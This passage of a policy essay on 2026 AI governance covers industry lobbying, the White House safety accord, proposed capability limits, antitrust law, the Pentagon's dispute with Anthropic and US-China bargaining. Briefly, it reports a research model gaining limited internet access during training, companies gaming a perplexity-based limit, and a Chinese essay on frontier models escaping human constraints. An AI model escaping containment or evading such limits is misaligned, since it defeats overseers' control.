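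So the industry split over SB 1047, a demanding bill, and came closer to agreement on the milder SB 53. Frontier AI companies were already publishing safety policies before SB 53 required it, so they had to change little to comply. They may also have learned from the fight over SB 1047 that voters wanted some regulation, and decided that a mild law would protect them from a harsher one. Either way, their acceptance of SB 53 is weak evidence that they would accept compulsory audits.

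OpenAI spoke well of the final RAISE Act, but its president was helping to fund the super PAC that opposed Alex Bores, one of the law's sponsors.

### Preemption, exports and data centres

Federal preemption united more of the industry than any state bill did. In their 2025 comments, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several venture capital firms all warned against a patchwork of state laws and asked the federal government to override them. The US Chamber of Commerce, the Business Roundtable and the Business Software Alliance took the same side. Carvão and colleagues note that supporters of preemption had different reasons. Large companies wanted one set of rules for products they sell everywhere, while investors wanted to spare start-ups the cost of complying with fifty sets.

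Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted federal AI rules, but they disagreed about whether states should lose their power to regulate AI before Congress had passed rules to replace state laws. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in June 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued against it in the New York Times and called for a federal transparency standard instead.

Export controls split the industry along commercial lines. Anthropic asked for stricter controls on chips, restrictions on exporting some model weights, and agreements with countries where smuggling was likely. Meta, which at the time published the weights of its main models, said controls on open weights would only weaken the United States. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the chip controls a failure in May 2025. Later that year, Microsoft and Amazon supported a bill that would have made chip makers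 offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China, and Nvidia opposed it.

These positions fit what each company sells or buys. Microsoft and Amazon wanted first claim on scarce chips, and Nvidia wanted more customers. Anthropic's position is consistent with its stated fear of authoritarian governments having powerful AI, but would also slow Chinese competitors. A company's position on exports therefore can't show whether it cares more about safety or profit.

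Companies agreed most about data centres. In the same round of comments, Amazon asked for faster permits and more power lines, and Microsoft said it was investing over $50 billion in American AI infrastructure that year. Anthropic, which wanted more regulation than the others, predicted that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

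The companies compete for the same chips, sites and electricity, but a policy that increases the supply can help all of them. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that data centres have provoked local opposition from supporters of both parties. If Mizruchi is right that business organises best when it feels threatened, this shared threat could bring the companies closer together on data centres than their shared interest in cheap power would.

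### The Frontier Model Forum

The companies' longest-running joint effort on safety is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum helps fund safety research and publishes reports on how to test models and manage risks. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

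The Forum can't stop a member from releasing a model or fine one that ignores its advice. Its members share things that help all of them and do little harm to any of them. If one company finds a trick that makes models explain how to build a weapon, the others can use the warning to fix their own models. A scandal at one company also damages public trust in the rest.

That makes the Forum useful, but membership is poor evidence that companies would give up a commercial lead for safety. Its members still took different sides on SB 1047.

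### The White House accord

Meta, one of the companies most opposed to regulation in 2025, supplied the draft of the accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. According to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), the idea came from a conversation Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that he was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch, and Huang gathered support for it.

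The result has under 400 words and four main points, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the terms. Each company should:

1. monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevent them from breaking into other systems;
2. have an internal team check that these controls work;
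3. hire an independent outside auditor to check them too;
4. give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing all this and making sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord mentions that turning these steps into law may make sense later, but it creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

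Zuckerberg told reporters that the White House AI safety accord was one "the whole industry could come to". An accord with that goal can ask only for what the most reluctant company will accept. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. Even so, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch. Both companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, so a general reluctance to join safety groups can't explain why they didn't sign.

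The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December the White House announced dates that it had agreed with the companies, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
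| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

These dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. But the pledges remain voluntary, and a company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, even if the audit has not begun. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The pledge on board meetings is weaker still, because companies only "will aim to" hold them, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

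How much auditors can publish also matters. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this information "could accelerate other AI developers".

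That reason is plausible, and publishing the evidence might have sped up the race. Removing it also means that rivals have to trust METR's judgement, since they can't check its reasoning. Anthropic has been more vocal than most companies in asking for outside scrutiny, so others may well remove at least as much.

### A proposal to limit capability

The accord covers how companies check their models, but not how powerful those models may become. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits on capability, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

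OpenAI's proposed limits would loosen over time. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) explains that a company would have to show that its safeguards work before crossing each limit. Altman and Brockman thought that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that wants what its makers intended, if it were far beyond their understanding.

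A limit needs a measure, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually came next at each of *N* points in a text, its loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8. If a better model gives each a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Lower numbers mean better prediction, so a ceiling on capability would be a floor on perplexity.

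Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return for OpenAI's and offered to work on shared measures. Companies rarely release such figures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

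Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and the developer rewards good results. Pachocki's measure covers only the stage before that. If two companies both stopped at a perplexity of 4, and one then spent ten times as much as the other on reinforcement learning, its model might be far more capable, but both would be within the limit. A company near the limit would also have a reason to seek a worse score, unlike on most tests, and could get one by, for instance, leaving the kind of text that the test uses out of its training data.

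Anthropic had proposed other measures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. The two companies may be in something like what game theorists call a battle of the sexes, in which both want a common measure but prefer different ones. A limit on loss would most constrain companies that get their gains from the early stage of training, while a limit on automated research would most constrain those that have automated the most.

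They also differ on who should impose the limits. As Kaplan describes it, Pachocki planned for each company to adopt common limits itself. Amodei wants legislation, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists principles that include a legal speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. By early December two rivals had exchanged data and agreed that some limit was desirable, but not on a number, a way to verify compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

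### Stopping alone

A company can also slow down on its own, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had since removed live internet access from frontier training and built a system to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

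Anthropic moved in the other direction when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Its 2023 safety policy had committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Kaplan told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while competitors went ahead.

The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI had found a fault in its own containment. An escaped model can harm OpenAI before it harms anyone else, so fixing the fault was worth a short delay whatever rivals did. Anthropic's old promise could have required it to pause until safety research caught up, however long that took. Rivals could have overtaken it in the meantime, and the danger from their models would have remained.

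OpenAI's pauses show that a frontier company can stop for days without collapsing, which weakens the claim that any delay is fatal. But they are little evidence of how a company would fare if it stopped for six months or a year.

### What competition law allows

Companies that want to slow down together have a legal problem as well as a strategic one. The Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some deals between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal whether or not they did any good. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A court could treat an agreement to delay new models as a limit on output, and anyone it harmed could sue for three times the damage.

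Good intentions do not exempt competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court answered that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous.

Governments have reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between AI companies. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay them. The carmakers settled without a trial. Leading AI companies could similarly use a safety agreement to keep out newcomers or avoid spending money on better products.

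Even so, the law leaves companies a good deal of room:

- They may lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition.
- Each may announce a limit and keep to it by its own choice, as long as they haven't secretly agreed to do so.
- Courts usually apply the more lenient test to joint research and technical standards.
- Warnings about security flaws seldom cause trouble if companies keep prices and product plans out of the discussion.

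Informal support from officials doesn't make an illegal agreement legal, as the Supreme Court held in a 1940 case about oil companies that claimed the government had approved of their scheme. A White House ceremony would therefore offer little protection to companies that agreed to hold back their models. Congress could exempt them or pass a law that requires all of them to slow down. Alaga and Schuett, who proposed coordinated pausing, also consider a legal requirement, and identify antitrust law as a major obstacle to private versions of their proposal.

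Competition law is thus a serious barrier to AI companies privately agreeing on how fast to develop AI, but it does little to explain why they disagree over legislation. OpenAI and Anthropic could lawfully have taken the same position on SB 1047.

### A joint statement on cryptography

The clearest example of close cooperation between rivals came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had told the American government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. Both also brought forward their own switch to newer, unaffected methods to the first half of 2027. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, calls the joint statement "rare".

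Each company relied on the other to keep the details secret, because if either had published them, the other's silence would have been useless. But neither had much to gain by publishing, since attackers could have used the information against its own systems and customers. The government could act as a go-between, engineers already had replacement methods that the weaknesses did not affect, and neither company had to slow down its AI research.

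### What separates agreement from disagreement

Rivals seem to cooperate most readily when it doesn't change their competitive positions. Safety warnings help every member of the Frontier Model Forum, and more electricity can help every company that builds data centres. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic expected to gain customers by revealing how to break encryption. By contrast, the chip bill would have given Nvidia's American customers an advantage at Nvidia's expense, and a limit on capability would stop the leading company before its rivals.

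It also helps when a rule requires little of the companies, judging by the fate of the three state bills. The companies accepted rules that mostly required them to publish and report, but fought over audits, shutdowns and large fines.

The government's role is harder to judge. It hosted the signing of the White House accord and advised both companies on the cryptography findings. The Frontier Model Forum appeared five days after seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. Officials may make cooperation possible by bringing rivals together and reducing their fear of antitrust suits. But companies may also cooperate to persuade officials that no law is needed, which would explain why the terms are mild.

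The accord, the exchange of loss figures and the cryptography statement all came after a run of alarming incidents in 2026, so another possible explanation is that companies became more worried. If so, they might now accept terms they would have refused in 2024. A good test would be an agreement that made the leading company hold back a model it was ready to sell. The White House accord does not require this, even after its new deadlines.

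## Do governments act as single actors on AI?

Anthropic signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, four days after an appeals court allowed the Pentagon to keep excluding the company as a security risk. The White House was partnering with a company that the Pentagon was treating as a threat. People trying to influence AI policy would have heard different answers about what the American government wanted, depending on which officials they asked.

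### Three ways to explain a government's actions

Most people explain a government's actions as they would a person's, by looking for a goal that makes the action sensible. The political scientist Graham Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that this habit hides a good deal, because a government is really a collection of large organisations and individual officials. Allison described three models:

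1. In the rational actor model, the government has one set of goals, considers its options and chooses the best.
2. In the organisational process model, the government is a set of organisations that follow standard procedures. What they do today depends mostly on the routines they already had.
3. In the bureaucratic politics model, officials with different goals and unequal power bargain with one another. The result may be something that none of them would have chosen.

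Allison compared the models to guesses about a chess game made by a viewer who sees only the moves on a screen. The viewer will first assume that a single player is moving the pieces and trying to win. If a rook and its pawns keep repeating the same attack, separate organisations may be moving their own pieces by routine. If the rook's move loses a knight for no gain but makes the rook more important, several players with their own ambitions may be sharing control of the pieces.

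Allison's main example was the American blockade of Cuba in 1962. In the first model, a rational actor might choose a blockade as a middle course between doing nothing and attacking. In the second, the Air Force matters because its existing plans called for a much larger air strike than the precise one some of President Kennedy's advisers had imagined. The third model is about how the advisers argued and changed sides.

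The historian Barton Bernstein argues in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the 1999 edition of Allison's book on the crisis neither explains it nor resolves the first edition's conceptual problems. The book's three models are flexible enough to fit almost any event afterwards, so it helps to ask what each one fails to explain.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

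American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. That autumn it told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not address the mass surveillance that AI made possible.

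On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence.

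The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic on 4 March, relying on two laws. One covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, while the other covers sabotage by "any person". Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, which reached different conclusions.

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. It had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly access Claude once the military had installed it. Lin found that the government's remaining argument was a lack of "trust", based mainly on what Anthropic had told the press.

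The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled the other way by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over its use in an overseas operation had left officials unsure whether it would work when they needed it. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for the company's views on regulation.

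The two courts applied different laws, so both could be right about the designations. They disagree more directly about why the government acted and how much the evidence shows. For instance, Lin found it undisputed that, before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation. She also noted that one agency whose requests Claude had refused, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version.

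On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It warned that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remained in force in the meantime.

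### What each model explains

The rational actor model explains the ultimatum fairly well. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that they "would never hold any veto power over" it. If one company could set conditions on military use, others might try, and punishing Anthropic would discourage them.

On this reading, even Hegseth's two threats make sense, because a negotiator who only wanted Anthropic to give in could use either one. They look contradictory because the Defense Production Act is for suppliers the country cannot do without, while the other law is for suppliers it cannot trust.

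Both courts reasoned roughly this way, attributing a single motive to the government. Lin thought it wanted to make an example of a critic, while the appeals majority thought it wanted tools that would work as expected. The single-actor model is harder to reconcile with what happened next. On the morning of 4 March, after Hegseth formally signed the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government would not have been close to signing a contract with Anthropic if it believed the company might sabotage its weapons.

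Routines explain why the ban spread so quickly. The government's personnel agency blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post, and the next day the nuclear regulator turned down a request to use it. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", and the reason given was "per POTUS" (the president). Other agencies took only temporary steps or none. Routine may also have made the Pentagon less flexible. In January, Hegseth had ordered staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so restrictions the department had accepted for over a year now violated its policy.

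But the decision to punish Anthropic broke with routine, which would have been to let the contract lapse. The Pentagon's security agency had given the company a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, but used a rarely invoked law instead. The Pentagon conceded in the California case that it had made procedural errors.

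The bureaucratic politics model best explains the contradictions. Lin found "two separate courses of action" inside the government, which was negotiating a contract by email while Hegseth and Trump attacked the company in public. Michael wrote the memo of 2 March that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", so he was not clearly a moderate who wanted a deal. He may have been carrying out his superior's decision while still hoping to avoid it, or the threats and the talks may have been parts of one plan. Only records of what the officials said to each other could settle that.

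Events in April are stronger evidence of division. White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. According to news reports that the California district court cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began using it. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, which was still defending the ban in court. Agencies were freer to use Anthropic's products because Lin had temporarily blocked the ban in late March, and even a single decision-maker might have changed their mind because of Mythos. Still, these events are easier to explain if some officials wanted the model's abilities more than they wanted to win the dispute with Anthropic.

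An outsider could draw a different lesson from each model. If the government is a rational actor, Anthropic needed to change what the Pentagon stood to gain or lose. If routines matter most, the important moment was in January, when Hegseth ordered the new contract clause. If policy comes from bargaining among officials, Anthropic needed allies inside the government, and Mythos seems to have attracted some.

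Anthropic had many allies outside the executive branch, and the American right was not united behind Hegseth. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers, technology trade associations and the libertarian Cato Institute. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's 2025 AI plan, was among the signatories. The only brief for the government came from Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump.

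### Factions on the American right

In April 2025, the policy researcher Jason Hausenloy (2025) described three groups pulling the administration in different directions. "Accelerationists", who include technology investors and companies such as Meta and Nvidia, wanted fast development with little regulation. National security hawks wanted to beat China, some by speeding America up and others by holding China back. Populists distrusted AI development because they feared for jobs or had religious objections to building "machine gods".

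The table shows some of what these groups had gained by early 2026. I separated the two kinds of hawk because they got very different results.

| Group | Leading figures | What it gained |
|---|---|---|
| Technology investors | Marc Andreessen, David Sacks, Sriram Krishnan | An executive order against state AI laws and permission for Nvidia to sell better chips to China (both December 2025) |
| Hawks who want to speed America up | Pete Hegseth, Emil Michael | The "any lawful use" clause (January 2026) and Anthropic's exclusion (March 2026) |
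| Hawks who want to hold China back | Mike Waltz, Josh Hawley | Limits on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China (April 2025), which the administration relaxed that summer |
| Populists and family groups | Steve Bannon, Marsha Blackburn, Michael Toscano | The defeat in Congress of a proposed ban on state AI laws (July 2025) |

The groups overlap. Hawley, a Republican senator, sides with the populists on regulation and the hawks on China. Sacks and Krishnan held White House posts on AI, and Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen's investment firm. That gave the investors an advantage over the populists, who had many voters but few officials.

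Hausenloy judged in April 2025 that the accelerationists and the more aggressive hawks together had the upper hand. Events over the rest of the year mostly supported this judgment. Waltz, whose post as national security adviser made him the best-placed of the China hawks, lost that job within weeks. In December, Trump approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. He also signed the order against state AI laws, which set up a task force to challenge those laws in court.

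The December order provoked Hawley and Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida. Bannon, a former White House strategist, told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that the dispute was "by far the most brutal fight in Washington". Tim Estes, who runs a children's online safety company, told the site that populists, family groups and China hawks had formed an alliance representing more than 80 per cent of Trump's base. Estes is on one side of the dispute and cited no poll, so his figure is unreliable. But the alliance did exist, and it had already helped defeat the ban on state AI laws in Congress.

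Blackburn, a Republican senator, said Trump had asked her to introduce a bill to create one federal rulebook for AI, with protections for children and creators, so he did not simply side with the investors. A president whose supporters disagree can give each group something, which gives them a reason to keep competing for his attention.

By late 2026 the administration had moved some way towards oversight. The White House accord committed companies to outside audits, which would have been surprising a year earlier. But the accord is voluntary and Meta's chief executive drafted it, so it does not show that the populists had won. Hausenloy had predicted that once the dangers became clear, accelerationists would call for guardrails, but only superficial ones. The accord fits that prediction so far, though thorough audits would count against the prediction. The year's alarming AI failures may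 explain the change better than any shift in the factions' strength.

### Does China's government have one AI policy?

Foreigners who study China's government are much like Allison's chess viewer. Officials seldom argue about policy in public, so outsiders see the decisions but not the discussions behind them, and can easily mistake the lack of public debate for agreement.

In the 1980s the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg developed an account of Chinese government that became known as "fragmented authoritarianism". In this account, China's top leaders can settle any question they attend to, but they can attend to only a few. Below them, ministries and provinces share power. Many have equal rank and can't give each other orders, so they have to bargain. Local officials also adapt national policies to suit themselves.

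Some of China's AI policy fits this description. After the government published a national AI plan in 2017, local governments competed to attract AI companies and build data centres. In July 2025 the country's leader, Xi Jinping, complained that provinces were all rushing into the same few industries, including AI. Bargaining also changed the rules for chatbots. The internet regulator proposed strict rules in April 2023 and issued a milder version three months later, after companies and scholars objected.

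Adam Bartley argues that this account fits events less and less well, because the Communist Party now treats strategic technology as a matter of national security. Local governments and private firms are under pressure to follow its goals. In 2023 the Party set up a central commission to direct science and technology policy across the ministries. In 2025 officials pressed Chinese technology companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips, although the companies had good commercial reasons to want them. Bartley calls the result a hybrid, in which central control and local autonomy remain in tension.

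The two accounts may describe different tasks. Beijing can monitor a few large companies' chip purchases much more easily than it can make thousands of local officials invest sensibly. If so, China's leaders could probably limit the most capable models, since few companies build them, but they would find it harder to control how the whole country uses AI.

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Because the agency's main concern is economic growth, its statement is stronger evidence of official interest in AI safety than the same statement from a security ministry would be.

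But China's government had already listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. An agency may also announce standards to claim the right to write them, as fragmented authoritarianism predicts. A published draft law that the other regulators supported would be much better evidence of a central decision.

The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theoretical journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It also said that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

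The journal's editors would not print such a claim carelessly, so the essay is evidence that senior officials consider the worry legitimate, but weaker evidence that they share it. *Qiushi* publishes both scholars' essays and Xi's speeches, and the scholars' essays have much less authority. The essay was also about global AI governance, and a country that is behind in AI has an interest in persuading the leading country to slow down. The essay is at most a sign of growing unity of belief, and it does not bind Chinese companies as a law would.

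### Europe and Britain

The European Union is divided by design, since its 27 national governments and an elected parliament must agree on most laws. During negotiations over the AI Act, France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken its requirements for the large general-purpose models that other products build on. According to Chatham House, a British think tank, they feared for their competitiveness, and each had a young AI company that it hoped would catch up with American rivals. Chatham House thinks the EU has since shifted away from safety, partly because of industry pressure and fear of an American backlash.

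Britain comes closer to being a single actor, because a prime minister with a majority in Parliament can usually pass the laws they want. But a united government may still prefer other goals to regulating AI. The Labour government that took office in 2024 promised AI regulation and had the power to pass it, but then concentrated on attracting American investment.

### How division at home affects agreements abroad

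A leader who negotiates with another country must also negotiate at home, where the result needs support from legislators, ministries, companies or voters. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game. He thought "the state" should be a plural noun, because central decision-makers disagree on nearly every important issue.

A country's "win-set" is the set of deals that could win enough support at home. Two governments can make a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap. Suppose possible AI deals lie on a scale from 0, the terms America would like best, to 10, the terms China would like best. If any deal up to 6 could win enough support in America, and any deal from 4 upwards could win enough in China, then any deal between 4 and 6 is possible. If the negotiators split the difference, they will settle on 5.

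Now suppose that hawks in Congress refuse to accept anything above 4.5. The possible deals shrink to those between 4 and 4.5, and splitting the difference gives 4.25. The American negotiator gets better terms by truthfully saying that Congress would reject worse ones. But if the hawks refuse anything above 3, no deal is possible. Congressional opposition can therefore strengthen a negotiator or rule out a deal, depending on how far it goes.

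This tactic works only if the other side believes that domestic opposition limits what the negotiator can concede. American officials can cite public fights in Congress, but Chinese officials who present their government as united have less evidence to offer, so appearing united can be a disadvantage in bargaining.

Division within governments can also make international agreement easier. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels. Putnam found that a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what the other countries were demanding. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus but "let himself be pushed" into it. American negotiators invited other countries to put more pressure on Washington. Neither the foreign pressure nor the domestic minorities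 would have been enough alone.

The historian David Milne (2011) challenged Putnam's theory in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, using archival research on the Vietnam talks. During those talks, people working for Richard Nixon's presidential campaign privately encouraged South Vietnam to hold out for a better deal under the next president, which complicates matters for any leader who hopes to manage both levels. A foreign government that sees deep division in Washington may likewise decide to wait.

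### The prospects of a US-China understanding

Chatham House considers an enforceable agreement between the United States and China politically unworkable at present. It argues that the United States hosts most of the leading companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to accept international limits. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. In Putnam's terms, the two countries' win-sets do not overlap, meaning that no such agreement could currently win the domestic approval it needs in both.

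The Bonn summit suggests looking for people in each government who want what the other side is asking for. China wants advanced chips, and Nvidia and the technology investors would be glad to sell them. Some Americans want China to adopt strict safety standards, and the events of November suggest that some Chinese officials want this too. Some people in both governments might therefore support trading chips for safety commitments.

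The trade could also be a bad deal, because China would get the computing power at once, while the safety commitments would be hard to check without the inspections it rejects. China hawks in Washington would oppose it, with some justification. Divided governments may find it easiest to agree on the terms their best-connected factions want, and those terms may not make anyone safer.

The populists could support a different kind of deal. Hausenloy notes that many of them fear a new cold war as well as AI itself, and imagines Trump negotiating mutual restraint with China, as in a nuclear arms treaty. But a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators could block it. Trump could avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but China would trust it less because a later president could drop it. America's negotiators would also have to promise restraint by companies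 that have so far accepted only voluntary commitments.

### The quarrel over copying American models

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard practice in talks with the Americans in July.

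Neither government can easily give way. OpenAI, Anthropic and the China hawks all want the copying to stop, and American factions rarely agree this much. If Chinese officials conceded the point, they would hurt some of their best companies and seem to admit that China's progress came from copying. No obvious group in Beijing wants what Washington is demanding, so the condition that made the Bonn deal possible is missing.

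America is less united about the resulting Chinese models. Many American companies use them because they are cheap and easy to adapt. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb and DoorDash as users, and proposed barring Chinese models from federal contract work. Companies that use these models have little reason to support a wider ban, but the developers of American models might welcome one.

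The quarrel is also about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If Washington is right, America could widen its lead by stopping distillation, and would need an agreement with China less. If the others are right, Chinese companies will stay close behind anyway, and an agreement is worth more to both sides.

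### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants to use that position to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use of AI.

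The G20 works by consensus, so the Compact can contain only terms that are politically acceptable in every member country. Chatham House warns that consensus bodies such as the United Nations tend to settle on the weak terms that all their members will accept. Human oversight should be the easiest of the four subjects to agree on, since few leaders would argue publicly for losing control. Independent checks will be much harder to agree on if they require China to open its models to foreigners. Members could avoid this by letting each country appoint its own inspectors, but then rivals would have to trust one another's inspectors.

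Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee requested in September. This weakens Britain's negotiating position, because it will be asking others to accept rules that it has not imposed on its own companies. But it could help Burnham at home. Ministers who worry about losing American investment would find it harder to object to rules that America had already endorsed, just as Schmidt found it easier to adopt a stimulus that other countries had demanded. Burnham is to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. If it drafts a bill during the talks, he is probably using the Compact to prepare the way for a law, but if it doesn't, the Compact may be a reason to put one off.

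## Do experts and intellectual leaders agree about AI?

Ministers who negotiate over AI can rarely judge for themselves whether humans might lose control of it, so they have to rely on experts. The advice they hear depends on how much those experts agree.

### When governments follow experts

Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection on experts and international policy, popularised the term "epistemic community". It means a network of recognised experts in some field who share four things:

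1. values that give them a reason to act;
2. beliefs about what causes a problem, and so about which policies would help;
3. standards for judging evidence;
4. a practical policy project.

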